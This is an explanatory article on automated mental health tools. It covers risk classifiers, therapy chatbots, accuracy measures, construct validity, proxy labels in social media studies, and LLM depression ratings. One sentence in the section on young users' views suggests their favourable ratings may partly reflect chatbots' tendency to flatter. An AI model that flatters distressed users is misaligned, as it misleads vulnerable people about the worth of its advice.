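# Automated mental health tools: validity, bias and privacy

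## What automated mental health tools do

Automated mental health tools are computer programs that estimate a person's psychological state or hold a conversation with someone in distress. The first kind, risk classifiers, analyse material that a person has produced, such as social media posts or phone data, and return a score or category for a risk such as depression or suicide. The second kind, chatbots, reply to a person's messages. Health services, schools and technology companies use classifiers to decide who needs attention, sometimes without the knowledge of the people being assessed. People mostly choose to use chatbots themselves, often late at night, and many don't tell anyone.

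### Risk classifiers

These tools can use almost any trace of behaviour as input. A health record holds diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions. A voice recording yields pitch, pace and pauses, and a phone or wristband logs movement and sleep. Depression is a construct, a state that nobody can observe directly, so a clinician or a program must infer it from signs such as these. The classifier usually outputs a number, and whoever runs the tool picks the threshold above which the program raises a flag.

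Developers build a classifier from labelled examples. They collect records from people whose condition they know, or think they know, and label each record, for example as "depressed" or "not depressed". They convert every record into numbers, such as the share of words that are "I" or "me". A training procedure then adjusts the weight on each number until the classifier's scores match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, developers test the classifier on people whose records were not used in training, because it can fit its training examples very well and still fail on other people.

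The computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury did some of the earliest work of this kind on social media. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (De Choudhury, 2025) reports that new mothers with signs of postpartum depression posted with less positive emotion, more negativity and more first-person pronouns. A later model used the complete Twitter archives of nearly 400 people to predict, before depression began, who was at risk of it, with an accuracy above 71%. De Choudhury and colleagues later combined Facebook posts with data from phones, wearable sensors and Bluetooth location trackers for 750 people. The predictions correlated with the participants' own reports of mood, stress and anxiety at 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are real but provide only weak evidence about any single person.

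Clinical assessments make the best labels, but they are slow and expensive, and they require researchers to approach vulnerable people directly. Many projects therefore use a proxy label, an easily collected sign such as a public post that mentions a diagnosis.

Standard questionnaires fall between the clinical interview and the proxy, and two of them recur throughout this field. On the PHQ-9, people report how often they have had each of nine problems over the past two weeks, including low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 drops the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, and runs to 24. Clinicians and researchers usually treat a total of 10 or more on either version as a positive screen, which is a reason to look further but not a diagnosis. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, covers suicidal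 thoughts and behavior, which the PHQ-8 leaves out. It separates passive thoughts, such as a wish not to wake up, from plans, preparation and attempts, a distinction that is lost when a classifier uses the single label "suicidal".

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. The numbers here are invented.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
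| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the population with the condition, is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A school counsellor or doctor who receives the flags wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are depressed. Here the PPV is 80 of 170, about 47%, so more than half of the flags are wrong even though sensitivity and specificity are fairly high. For a rarer outcome, such as a suicide attempt, the same two rates would give a far lower PPV.

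Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is the least informative of these measures. The hypothetical tool classifies 890 out of 1,000 people correctly, fewer than the 900 that a program would get right by never flagging anyone.

A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the severity, and said it was tuning the thresholds.

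AUC sums up a tool's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not measure calibration, which is how closely the scores agree with the severity or frequency actually found. If a well-calibrated tool gives each person in a large group a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 of them turn out to be cases. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. A clinician who acts on the score itself, and not only on how a person ranks against others, needs a tool that both ranks people well and is well calibrated.

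### Chatbots, scripted and generative

The first well-known chatbot to imitate a therapist was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 as an experiment in natural language. It responded to keywords. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that when someone mentioned trouble with their mother, ELIZA would ask to hear more about her. Users found this comforting, which surprised and later dismayed Weizenbaum.

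For decades, therapy chatbots, programs designed to deliver psychological support or treatment, relied on replies written in advance. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) distinguishes decision trees, which lead the user down fixed branches, from retrieval systems, which use keywords or machine learning to select the best reply from a fixed stock. Woebot, the most famous retrieval system, delivered short daily dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on patterns of thought. With either design, a clinician can check every possible reply before any patient sees it, but the chatbot repeats itself and responds poorly to anything the script's writers did not foresee.

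A therapy chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text, generates each reply from scratch. This lets it follow unexpected turns in the conversation, but it can also produce sentences that no clinician would have approved. Research has moved quickly towards this design, and LLM-based systems accounted for 45% of new studies of mental health chatbots in 2024, according to a review cited by Shankar, Lim and Xu (2026) in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. The market has moved too. Woebot's makers discontinued the app in 2025, and its competitor Wysa now runs generative AI inside a fixed framework, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*.

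General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the same technology as the newer therapy chatbots, but they have no clinical purpose, treatment plan or defined group of patients. People still bring them their troubles, so somebody has to decide how the product should respond to a user who mentions self-harm. Mira Vale, a sociologist who has studied the developers of mental health AI for six years, observes in *Building the Moral Infrastructure of Mental Health AI* (2026) that product and safety teams make such decisions, sometimes with clinicians' advice and rarely through any public process.

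A single product can also combine both kinds of tool, with a risk classifier running behind a chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative. Automated systems and trained reviewers look for signs of trouble in the user's conversations, and OpenAI may then notify the nominated person.

### How many people use them

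About one in six US adults appears to use AI tools for mental health information or advice. The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had done so in the past year, as had 28% of those under 30. Much of this use resembles looking something up. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with the tool as they might with a companion, which is close to the one in ten who use chatbots for emotional support in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

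Other surveys have found higher figures. In the surveys of adults collected in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, they range from 24% to 47%, and *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites about 37% for the United Kingdom and 28% for Australia. Some of the spread must come from differences in who answered and what counted as support. KFF and Pew used samples meant to represent the whole adult population, so their lower figures are the safer guide for the United States.

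Use is growing fast among young people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in a slightly differently worded survey a year earlier. Of those who had asked, 63.3% had told no one.

The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this amounts to 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related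 work* (2026) reported that the user base had passed 900 million by February 2026 but gave no new share. If the share were unchanged, the weekly figure would be about 1.35 million people.

The 1.2 million figure comes from an automated risk classifier, not from interviews. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of sensitive conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and used the classifier to look for matches in real traffic. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the true cases, as with a test for a rare disease. It published no error rate with the estimate and warned that the figures might change significantly as its methods improved. The count also leaves out anyone who did not reveal their intentions to the chatbot. The estimate supports the claim that suicidal conversations with ChatGPT are a mass phenomenon, but it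 is too uncertain to support a much more precise claim.

### The case for using them

The argument for automation begins with a shortage of mental health workers. Shankar and colleagues cite a global median of 13 per 100,000 people. In low- and middle-income countries, more than 75% of people with severe mental disorders receive no treatment, and even in rich countries more than half receive none. A program that costs little to run for each additional user therefore looks attractive.

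Chatbot use is related to the cost and availability of care. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, though the uninsured are also younger. Among people who had used AI for any health question, physical or mental, 19% named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason and 18% named the lack of a regular provider or an appointment, but far more, 65%, named speed. Chatbots also reach people who are already receiving medical attention. McBain and colleagues found that chatbot use was more common among young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health than among those who had not.

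Researchers report availability at night more often than any other advantage. It appears in 26 of the 27 studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed. In one of them, children with cancer used a chatbot only at night, for anxieties that daytime services had not dealt with. Nineteen of the studies also report that anonymity encourages people to disclose. These counts don't measure the size of the benefit, but other evidence also shows that people want privacy. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 18% of US adults said they used chatbots for health information that they were uncomfortable talking about.

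Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people with mental health conditions in the United Kingdom, who valued chatbots' lack of judgement and the freedom to disclose at their own pace. The interviewees said chatbots helped with everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness but were inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. If they are right, the argument that chatbots improve access to care is weakest for the people who most need it.

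Young users seem to view chatbots more favorably than the general public does. In a survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of young users found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. Among the adults surveyed by Kikuchi and colleagues, 36% thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, and 17% thought they do more to help. These figures do not show whether anyone recovered, which has to be tested in clinical trials.

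The argument for classifiers is that questionnaires reach few people, at long intervals, and rely on memory, whereas posts and sensor readings accumulate daily. Some researchers trust the sensors over the patient. One psychologist told Vale that "people are very unreliable" as reporters of their own state. Vale argues persuasively that this preference, which looks like a point of method, is a moral choice about whose account of distress has authority. Trusting sensors over patients is also difficult in practice, because the mood and anxiety scores researchers use to check the sensors are very often self-reports.

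### Three failures in one product

Tools in both families can fail in three ways. They can measure something other than the state they are meant to measure. They can be biased, either working less well for some groups or doing them more harm. They can also expose what people disclosed.

Gaggle, a monitoring product for American schools, has had problems with validity, bias and privacy. According to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), its software scans what about 6 million students write and search for on school accounts and devices. An algorithm picks out possible signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if the matter looks serious. The school district of Vancouver, Washington, signed a three-year contract for $328,036, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. Staff there say the alerts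 have led them to students who might otherwise have struggled in silence.

Words about distress are a poor measure of distress. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported that Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". If the officials' judgements were correct, the PPV across all types of alert was little more than one in three.

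Alerts also harm some students more than others. In the Vancouver records, Bryan and Lurye found that screenshots had potentially outed at least six students to school officials after the students wrote about being gay or transgender or about struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family, and the board later dropped the product. These cases show that the harm is unequal, but error rates for each group would be needed to tell whether the software also makes more mistakes about LGBTQ+ students.

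The reporters got the Vancouver records when they asked the district what kind of writing set off the alerts. Officials accidentally sent them links to almost 3,500 student documents, with names unredacted and no password required. Gaggle now requires a login to view the screenshots, but only after 72 hours. Until then the links stay open so that staff who receive an alert on a phone late at night can read it quickly.

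## How a mental state becomes a label for a classifier

Many of Gaggle's false alarms arose because it treated certain words as signs of distress. A developer who trains a classifier can make the same mistake earlier, when deciding which people in the training data count as depressed. The classifier learns only from these labels, so if people are labeled "depressed" because they post in a depression forum, a successful classifier identifies forum members. It will still look accurate in any test that uses the same kind of labels.

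### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term construct validity while deciding what evidence should accompany a published test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account. A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give pupils both and compare the marks. Researchers can't check a measure of depression this way, because interviews, questionnaires and behaviour are all fallible signs of it.

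Cronbach and Meehl answered this by looking at how the construct fits into a wider theory. They called this theory a nomological network, meaning a set of laws that connect the construct to things people can observe and to other constructs. The network for depression might include the laws that depressed people sleep badly, lose interest in what they used to enjoy and improve with effective treatment. Researchers may interpret a test as measuring depression to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. If a single prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong, but repeated failures count against the claim that the test measures depression. On this view, validity is a matter of degree and applies to an interpretation of the scores.

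One familiar kind of support is criterion evidence, which compares a classifier's scores with an outcome that people already accept. Researchers could compare depression scores with diagnostic interviews held in the same week, or with diagnoses that clinicians make over the following year, but the evidence is only as good as those interviews or diagnoses.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) added two requirements. Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of the same trait that use very different methods, so a depression score computed from someone's posts should agree with a clinician's rating and with the person's own PHQ-9 total. Discriminant evidence is the absence of strong agreement with measures of other things, so the same score should correlate less with anxiety, or with a habit of talking openly about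 feelings, than with depression.

Both requirements matter because every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, although these are different traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates probably formed one general opinion of each child and rated every trait to match it.

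Suppose a classifier computes a depression score from people's posts, and the score correlates at 0.40 with a depression questionnaire. It also correlates at 0.38 with an anxiety questionnaire and at 0.75 with an anxiety score computed from the same posts. Some correlation is expected because depression and anxiety overlap, but these figures would mean that the score barely distinguishes the two conditions and depends heavily on how people write online. A developer who checked only the correlation with the depression questionnaire might report a success without discovering either problem.

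### Random error in labels

Even a measure of the right thing contains random error. Someone may fill in a questionnaire after a bad night, or an interviewer may misjudge an answer. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, so at a reliability of 0.81, 19% of the variation is random error.

Noise makes two measures look less related than the traits behind them. A correlation is the covariance of two scores, which records how far they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other, they leave the covariance unchanged and widen both standard deviations. The result is the attenuation formula:

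observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.81 and 0.64, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.58. The share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 64% to 33%. Even a perfect true correlation would be observed as 0.72.

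The formula can also be used to estimate the true correlation from an observed one. De Choudhury's predictions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 with participants' own reports. If we assume that both measures had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlations would be about 0.38 to 0.5, so noise would explain only part of the weakness. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent revision of Campbell and Fiske's method, deals with error more directly by using several indicators of each trait and estimating the correlations between the underlying variables.

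Such corrections don't help when a measure is consistently wrong. Researchers can determine with near-perfect reliability whether an account follows a schizophrenia charity on Twitter, but this may still be a poor indicator of who has schizophrenia. When two measures share errors, for instance because both depend on what a person is willing to admit, the observed correlation can even be higher than the true one.

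### The common proxies

Researchers began to predict mental illness from social media in 2013, mostly with labels that were easy to collect. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies published up to 2018, about half of them on depression. Twenty-five studies treated membership of a community or a link to an account as a sign of illness. Another 17 relied on users' own statements that they had a condition, and 10 on keywords. Only 14 gave participants a screening questionnaire, and one used diagnostic codes from medical records. Many studies combined methods, but 33 accepted their first labels without further checks. None discussed which method was appropriate for establishing construct validity.

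The healthy comparison group is often a proxy too. In 23 of the studies, researchers drew it at random from the platform's users, some of whom must have had the condition. In 22, they used people who had not mentioned having a condition.

The easiest proxy for mental illness is affiliation. A researcher labels everyone who follows a mental health charity's account or posts in a support forum as ill, although relatives, nurses and campaigners follow the same accounts. Self-reported diagnosis is a stricter proxy. A program searches for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression", and someone usually removes the jokes and quotations by hand. The remaining people are all willing to announce a diagnosis in public, and some may have diagnosed themselves. A third method adds clinicians, who read each self-report with some of the surrounding posts and keep those that seem genuine, but they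 can't examine the person or see a medical history.

### A test on diagnosed patients

In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues copied the labelling methods of earlier published studies and tested all three proxies on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia. De Choudhury co-wrote the paper, so the criticism came from within the field.

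The affiliation dataset included 861 English-language followers of @sardaa, the Twitter account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers. The self-report dataset included 412 users who had announced a diagnosis. Two psychiatrists then read posts from 635 people who had reported a diagnosis, seeing each announcement with the ten posts before it and the ten after, and the team kept 153 whose reports looked genuine. The psychiatrists agreed well on which reports were genuine (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Each dataset also had a control group of ordinary Twitter users who had not mentioned schizophrenia and had similar numbers of posts and followers.

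The patient dataset was much harder to assemble. Hospitals recruited 88 people aged 15 to 35 with a primary psychotic disorder, confirmed in a structured diagnostic interview, and 55 healthy controls whom earlier studies had screened. All provided their entire Facebook or Twitter archives.

The team turned each person's writing into 550 numbers. Five hundred represented the most frequent words and short phrases, weighted to favour those that set one person's writing apart. The other 50 came from a psychological dictionary that sorts words into categories such as anger, negation and the body. The researchers tried several standard algorithms. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, worked best on the proxy datasets.

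The researchers first measured each model by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on most of a dataset and testing it on the rest. They then tested every model on 20 patients and 9 healthy people whose data no model had used. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Training data | Cases / controls | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patient test | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
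|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-report checked by clinicians | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The best and worst models in cross-validation swapped places when tested on patients. The affiliation model had an AUC of 0.20, which is much worse than guessing and means that it scored the healthy person higher than the patient in about four pairs out of five. The clinician-checked model did no better than chance. It classified about 55% of the people in the test correctly, whereas calling everyone a patient would have been correct for about 69%.

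Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale of attitudes to the church, which its makers checked by comparing churchgoers with people who stayed away. The two groups should differ, but attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude. Some people in each group will hold the views expected of the other, so a scale that separated the groups almost perfectly would be suspect. Following a charity is also an imperfect sign of a mental state, so a cross-validated AUC of 0.95 suggests that the model learned what the charity's followers write about.

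The errors support this reading. One healthy participant had joked about being mentally ill because of a phone setting. The affiliation model classed this person as having schizophrenia because it gave large positive weights to "mental", "health" and "illness". The clinician-checked model misclassified another healthy participant because of words such as "creepy", "hell" and "help", which the person had used in casual talk and when discussing popular culture.

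The models missed patients for the same reason. One patient swore a lot, and the affiliation model treated swearing as a sign of health, presumably because people who follow a charity's account tend to post more politely than the average user. Another patient wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. The clinician-checked model detected no disclosure of symptoms and classed that patient as healthy.

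Ernala and colleagues also compared the features each model relied on. "Stigma", "depression" and the name of a mental health discussion hashtag raised a person's score in the affiliation model but rarely occurred in patients' writing. "I'm" lowered the score in that model and raised it in the model trained on patients. The researchers concluded that the proxy models had learned the language of people who discuss schizophrenia openly and seek support on Twitter. The patients mostly had private accounts and did not do either of these things.

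### How far to trust the result

The test set was so small that misclassifying one more patient lowers a model's sensitivity by five percentage points, and misclassifying one more healthy person raises its false alarm rate by eleven. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the AUC is about 0.67 to 0.97 for the patient model and about 0.28 to 0.74 for the clinician-checked model. These ranges overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. The affiliation model's range, roughly 0.01 to 0.39, is entirely below chance, so bad luck probably doesn't explain its poor result.

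The change of platform is a more serious problem. The proxy models learned from Twitter, but 99% of the posts in the patient dataset came from Facebook, where people write at greater length and for a different audience. Some of the fall in AUC may therefore reflect the change of site. Ernala and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared the vocabulary of the two sites with a measure on which 1 means identical. They obtained 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls, and treated the sites as equivalent. But the same kind of measure also gave 0.98 for the similarity between the clinician-checked Twitter data and the patient data, and the model still failed to transfer, so a high score is little assurance that a model trained on one dataset will work on another.

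The patient model may also have had an unfair advantage. Facebook supplied the archives of 73 of the 88 patients (83%) but only 32 of the 55 controls (58%), so a model could have gained some accuracy just by telling Facebook writing from Twitter writing. The experiment is good evidence that a model can have high internal accuracy and still fail on patients, but weaker evidence about how much of the failure was caused by the labels. It also leaves open whether the same is true of proxies for depression.

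### People who disclose, and when

In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) revisited a widely used Twitter dataset from 2015, in which the depressed group consisted of people who had announced a diagnosis of depression. They collected the same accounts' posts up to 2021. One author then looked for evidence of depression in up to 30 tweets per person from a given period, reading those that most raised a classifier's score.

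In 2012–2015, 76% of the depressed group showed at least some evidence of depression, but this fell to 45% in 2015–2018 and 39% in 2018–2021. Depression comes and goes and many people recover, yet in a dataset with one permanent label per person, every later post is labeled as the writing of a depressed person. The control group also had errors, since about 4% of it showed strong evidence of depression in the original period. These percentages are rough because two outside readers who checked a sample agreed only moderately with the first reader, and 30 tweets may leave out a good deal of evidence.

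The classifier's AUC went from 0.71 in the first period to 0.66 and then 0.68, although a classifier that detected depression should have become far less accurate as the signs of it faded. Harrigian and Dredze suspect that it partly detected a lasting feature of people who disclose. The depressed group had disproportionately many fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the control group had unusually many daily horoscopes. Filters can remove tweets like these, but a general willingness to write in public about sex, drugs and family quarrels is harder to remove. This willingness was common in the depressed group and would persist after recovery.

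The same study partly supports the use of self-reports. Most of the people who announced a diagnosis showed signs that fit the clinical criteria at around that time. Harrigian and Dredze recommend keeping the method but recording the date of diagnosis and any other conditions, and matching the control group more closely on traits such as personality and interests. This seems right for studies of people who disclose a diagnosis, but it does not account for those who never do. Their number probably differs between communities, which is one way that label bias arises.

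### Transfer between datasets

Classifiers that pick up the peculiarities of their training data should do worse on other data. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on data from one platform and found that they performed substantially worse on data from another. The three researchers also identified confounding factors that can make a classifier seem to work better than it does.

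Two datasets from the same platform can differ almost as much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, point out that three well-known depression datasets, all from Reddit, include different forums, span different periods and identify depressed users in different ways. One remedy is to restrict what a model may use. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) compared BERT, a language model that could use any pattern in the text, with models that had to base their decisions on signs of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. On an unfamiliar dataset, the restricted models usually did better. Cronbach and Meehl's theory would predict this result, because symptoms, unlike the habits of a particular forum, belong to the network around depression.

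The problem persists in more recent work. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) trained models of the BERT family to sort posts from a public collection into four mental health categories. The average AUC was about 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection, but only 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit posts and about 0.60 on Twitter posts. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from nearly 0.9 on the held-out posts to about 0.3 on Reddit. All the labels were proxies, so some of the drop may come from categories that meant slightly different things in each dataset.

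BERT dates from 2018, and larger models have done better in a different setting. *DepressLLM* (2025) describes an LLM adapted to detect depression in personal narratives. Its developers tested it on DAIC-WOZ, a set of recorded interviews outside its training data, whose participants also completed the PHQ-8. At the usual PHQ-8 cutoff of 10, it reached an AUC of 0.88. GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model now well behind the best, scored 0.875 without adaptation. On a second set of narratives, about stress and mood, the adapted model scored 0.83 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.78.

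Task-specific training may add little to what a general model can already do. *MLlm-DR* (2025) describes a model trained on Chinese interviews and tested on English ones, with the text translated. Its F1 score was 0.68, the same as that of a small general model with no training for the task. It tracked severity more closely, but its estimates were still off by an average of four points on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, an error that can easily put a person on the wrong side of the cutoff.

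Xian, Ni and Wang (2025) tested four LLMs in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment*. The best one was good at detecting depression in clinical interviews but agreed poorly with a human rater on its severity, especially in mild cases.

These results are encouraging, but the task is easier because an interviewer asks people about their mood, which a Twitter feed may never mention. The labels in DAIC-WOZ also come from a standard questionnaire, so better labels and richer material may explain the improvement as much as better models do. None of these three studies repeats the harder test of Ernala and colleagues, in which a model trained on social media proxies has to recognise patients.

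### Better measures

Label quality matters more as models get stronger, because a stronger model can reproduce a bad label more faithfully. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) argues that the field has three bad measurement habits. Changing them would require cooperation between computer science and clinical psychology, which are Shani and Stade's own disciplines.

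One objection to the labels is that some come from unvalidated measures, such as social media proxies and questions that researchers make up themselves. Even asking people whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression is less reliable than it seems, since their answers agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews.

Shani and Stade also criticize the division of people into the ill and the well. Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 63 used two categories. Yet most research on the structure of depression and anxiety finds a continuum. Symptoms below the diagnostic threshold already impair people's lives, and individuals move back and forth across the threshold from week to week. Shani and Stade cite a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, which researchers often split at about 19. People who score 18 and 20 then get opposite labels, while people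 who score 20 and 60 get the same one. Splitting the scores this way discards information, lowers reliability and makes real effects harder to detect.

Shani and Stade also question studying one disorder at a time. Someone with one anxiety disorder is six times as likely as other people to have another, and between 20% and 50% of people with anorexia later develop bulimia. Treatments for one condition often relieve others. A classifier labelled "depression" may therefore be responding to something that many disorders share. Two patients diagnosed with major depression may also have no symptoms in common. Shani and Stade suggest measuring individual symptoms and processes that cut across diagnoses, such as avoidance or fear.

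Shani and Stade accept that the case against categories has a limit, because a clinician has to decide whether or not to offer treatment. This is a reason to apply a threshold when someone acts on a score, but it doesn't require training a model on labels that no longer distinguish a score of 20 from one of 60.

### Imperfect standards

A defender of proxies can reply that the recommended measures are also flawed. Questionnaires depend on people's insight and honesty, and some depression scales partly measure anxiety or general distress. The PHQ-9 was designed for primary care, and it has low specificity and a low positive predictive value in specialist psychiatric clinics. It also leaves out symptoms such as self-dislike. Diagnostic manuals differ slightly, and clinicians disagree. If every standard is imperfect, the patient test by Ernala and colleagues compared two fallible labels.

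The objection is sound but limited, and Cronbach and Meehl had already accepted it. They thought that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is supposed to check, and that a new measure can eventually become better than its standard. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers were credible because they roughly agreed with it. Thermometers soon proved better, because observers could agree on a reading and samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading every time, and they have since replaced touch as the standard.

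Language analysis could in principle measure depression better than the clinical interview does. It would have to give consistent results across platforms and years and predict outcomes such as recovery better than interviews do. So far, classifiers trained on proxies have tended to lose much of their accuracy when the data change. Clinical measures have errors too, but decades of research have described many of them, including the settings in which the PHQ-9 works badly. The errors of a new proxy are mostly unknown until someone tests it on patients.

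Shani and Stade recommend an "n+1" approach, in which researchers who can't use the best measure take one step up from the one they had planned. Someone planning to write a single question can look for one that other researchers have validated. Someone using Twitter self-reports can interview a subsample and report how well the self-reports match the interviews. At a minimum, a paper should say that its variable is a Twitter disclosure and not a diagnosis.

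Shani and Stade's most ambitious suggestion is a large shared dataset built from diagnostic interviews, which many university clinics already conduct and often record. Each interview provides a speech sample and a trained clinician's severity rating. Because confidentiality makes such recordings hard to share, as it does clinical data in general, they propose releasing only numerical features extracted from the language. That would let many more researchers train models on clinical labels. But features fixed in advance are of limited use to an LLM, which reads the full text, so the newest models would benefit least.

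## What changes when a language model does the rating

A general LLM can rate a person's depression from a transcript and an instruction, without training on labelled examples. The instruction can name the PHQ-8 symptoms directly, which avoids the proxy labels that caused errors in the classifiers tested by Ernala and colleagues. But the developer still has to choose a model, word the instruction and convert the reply into a number, and these decisions can affect the score more than differences between patients do.

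### How a model becomes a rater

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined such decisions systematically to produce 880 raters, each a complete set-up. Lin used 11 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and gave each either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation. The request had five wordings. One asked the model to fill in the PHQ-8 for the participant, and another addressed it as an experienced psychiatrist. Others told it to answer as if it were the participant, to use indirect cues such as tone and avoidance, or to count any symptom the participant had not mentioned as absent.

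The model rated each symptom with a digit from 0 to 3, with a letter from A ("not at all") to D ("nearly every day"), or with the same letters in reverse order. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible answer, so Lin also needed a rule for turning probabilities into a score. Suppose that for the question about sleep, a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Taking the most likely answer gives a score of 3, while averaging the answers weighted by probability gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.

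Five wordings, three formats and two rules make 30 ways to rate the eight symptoms and add them up. Lin also asked for the total directly, in digits only, which adds another ten. With two versions of the transcript and 11 models, that makes 40 × 2 × 11 = 880 raters.

### The same interviews, 880 times

Every rater scored the same 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, the collection on which DepressLLM was tested. Of the participants, 30.2% had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Each rater flagged anyone it scored at 10 or more.

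No participant received the same decision from all 880 raters. Half of the raters flagged one participant whose own PHQ-8 total was 5. Some of this variation came from bad raters, since 39% had an AUC below 0.70 and the worst, at 0.34, ranked people worse than guessing. But even among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two drawn at random disagreed on 40% of participants on average.

With stricter selection, disagreement fell to 12% of participants among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity all reached 0.70. However, a clinic can't select raters this way until it has questionnaire results to check them against, so Lin also looked at 44 raters that a careful developer might have chosen in advance. These used a plain or psychiatrist wording, digits, weighted averages and summed symptoms, and they disagreed on 31% of participants.

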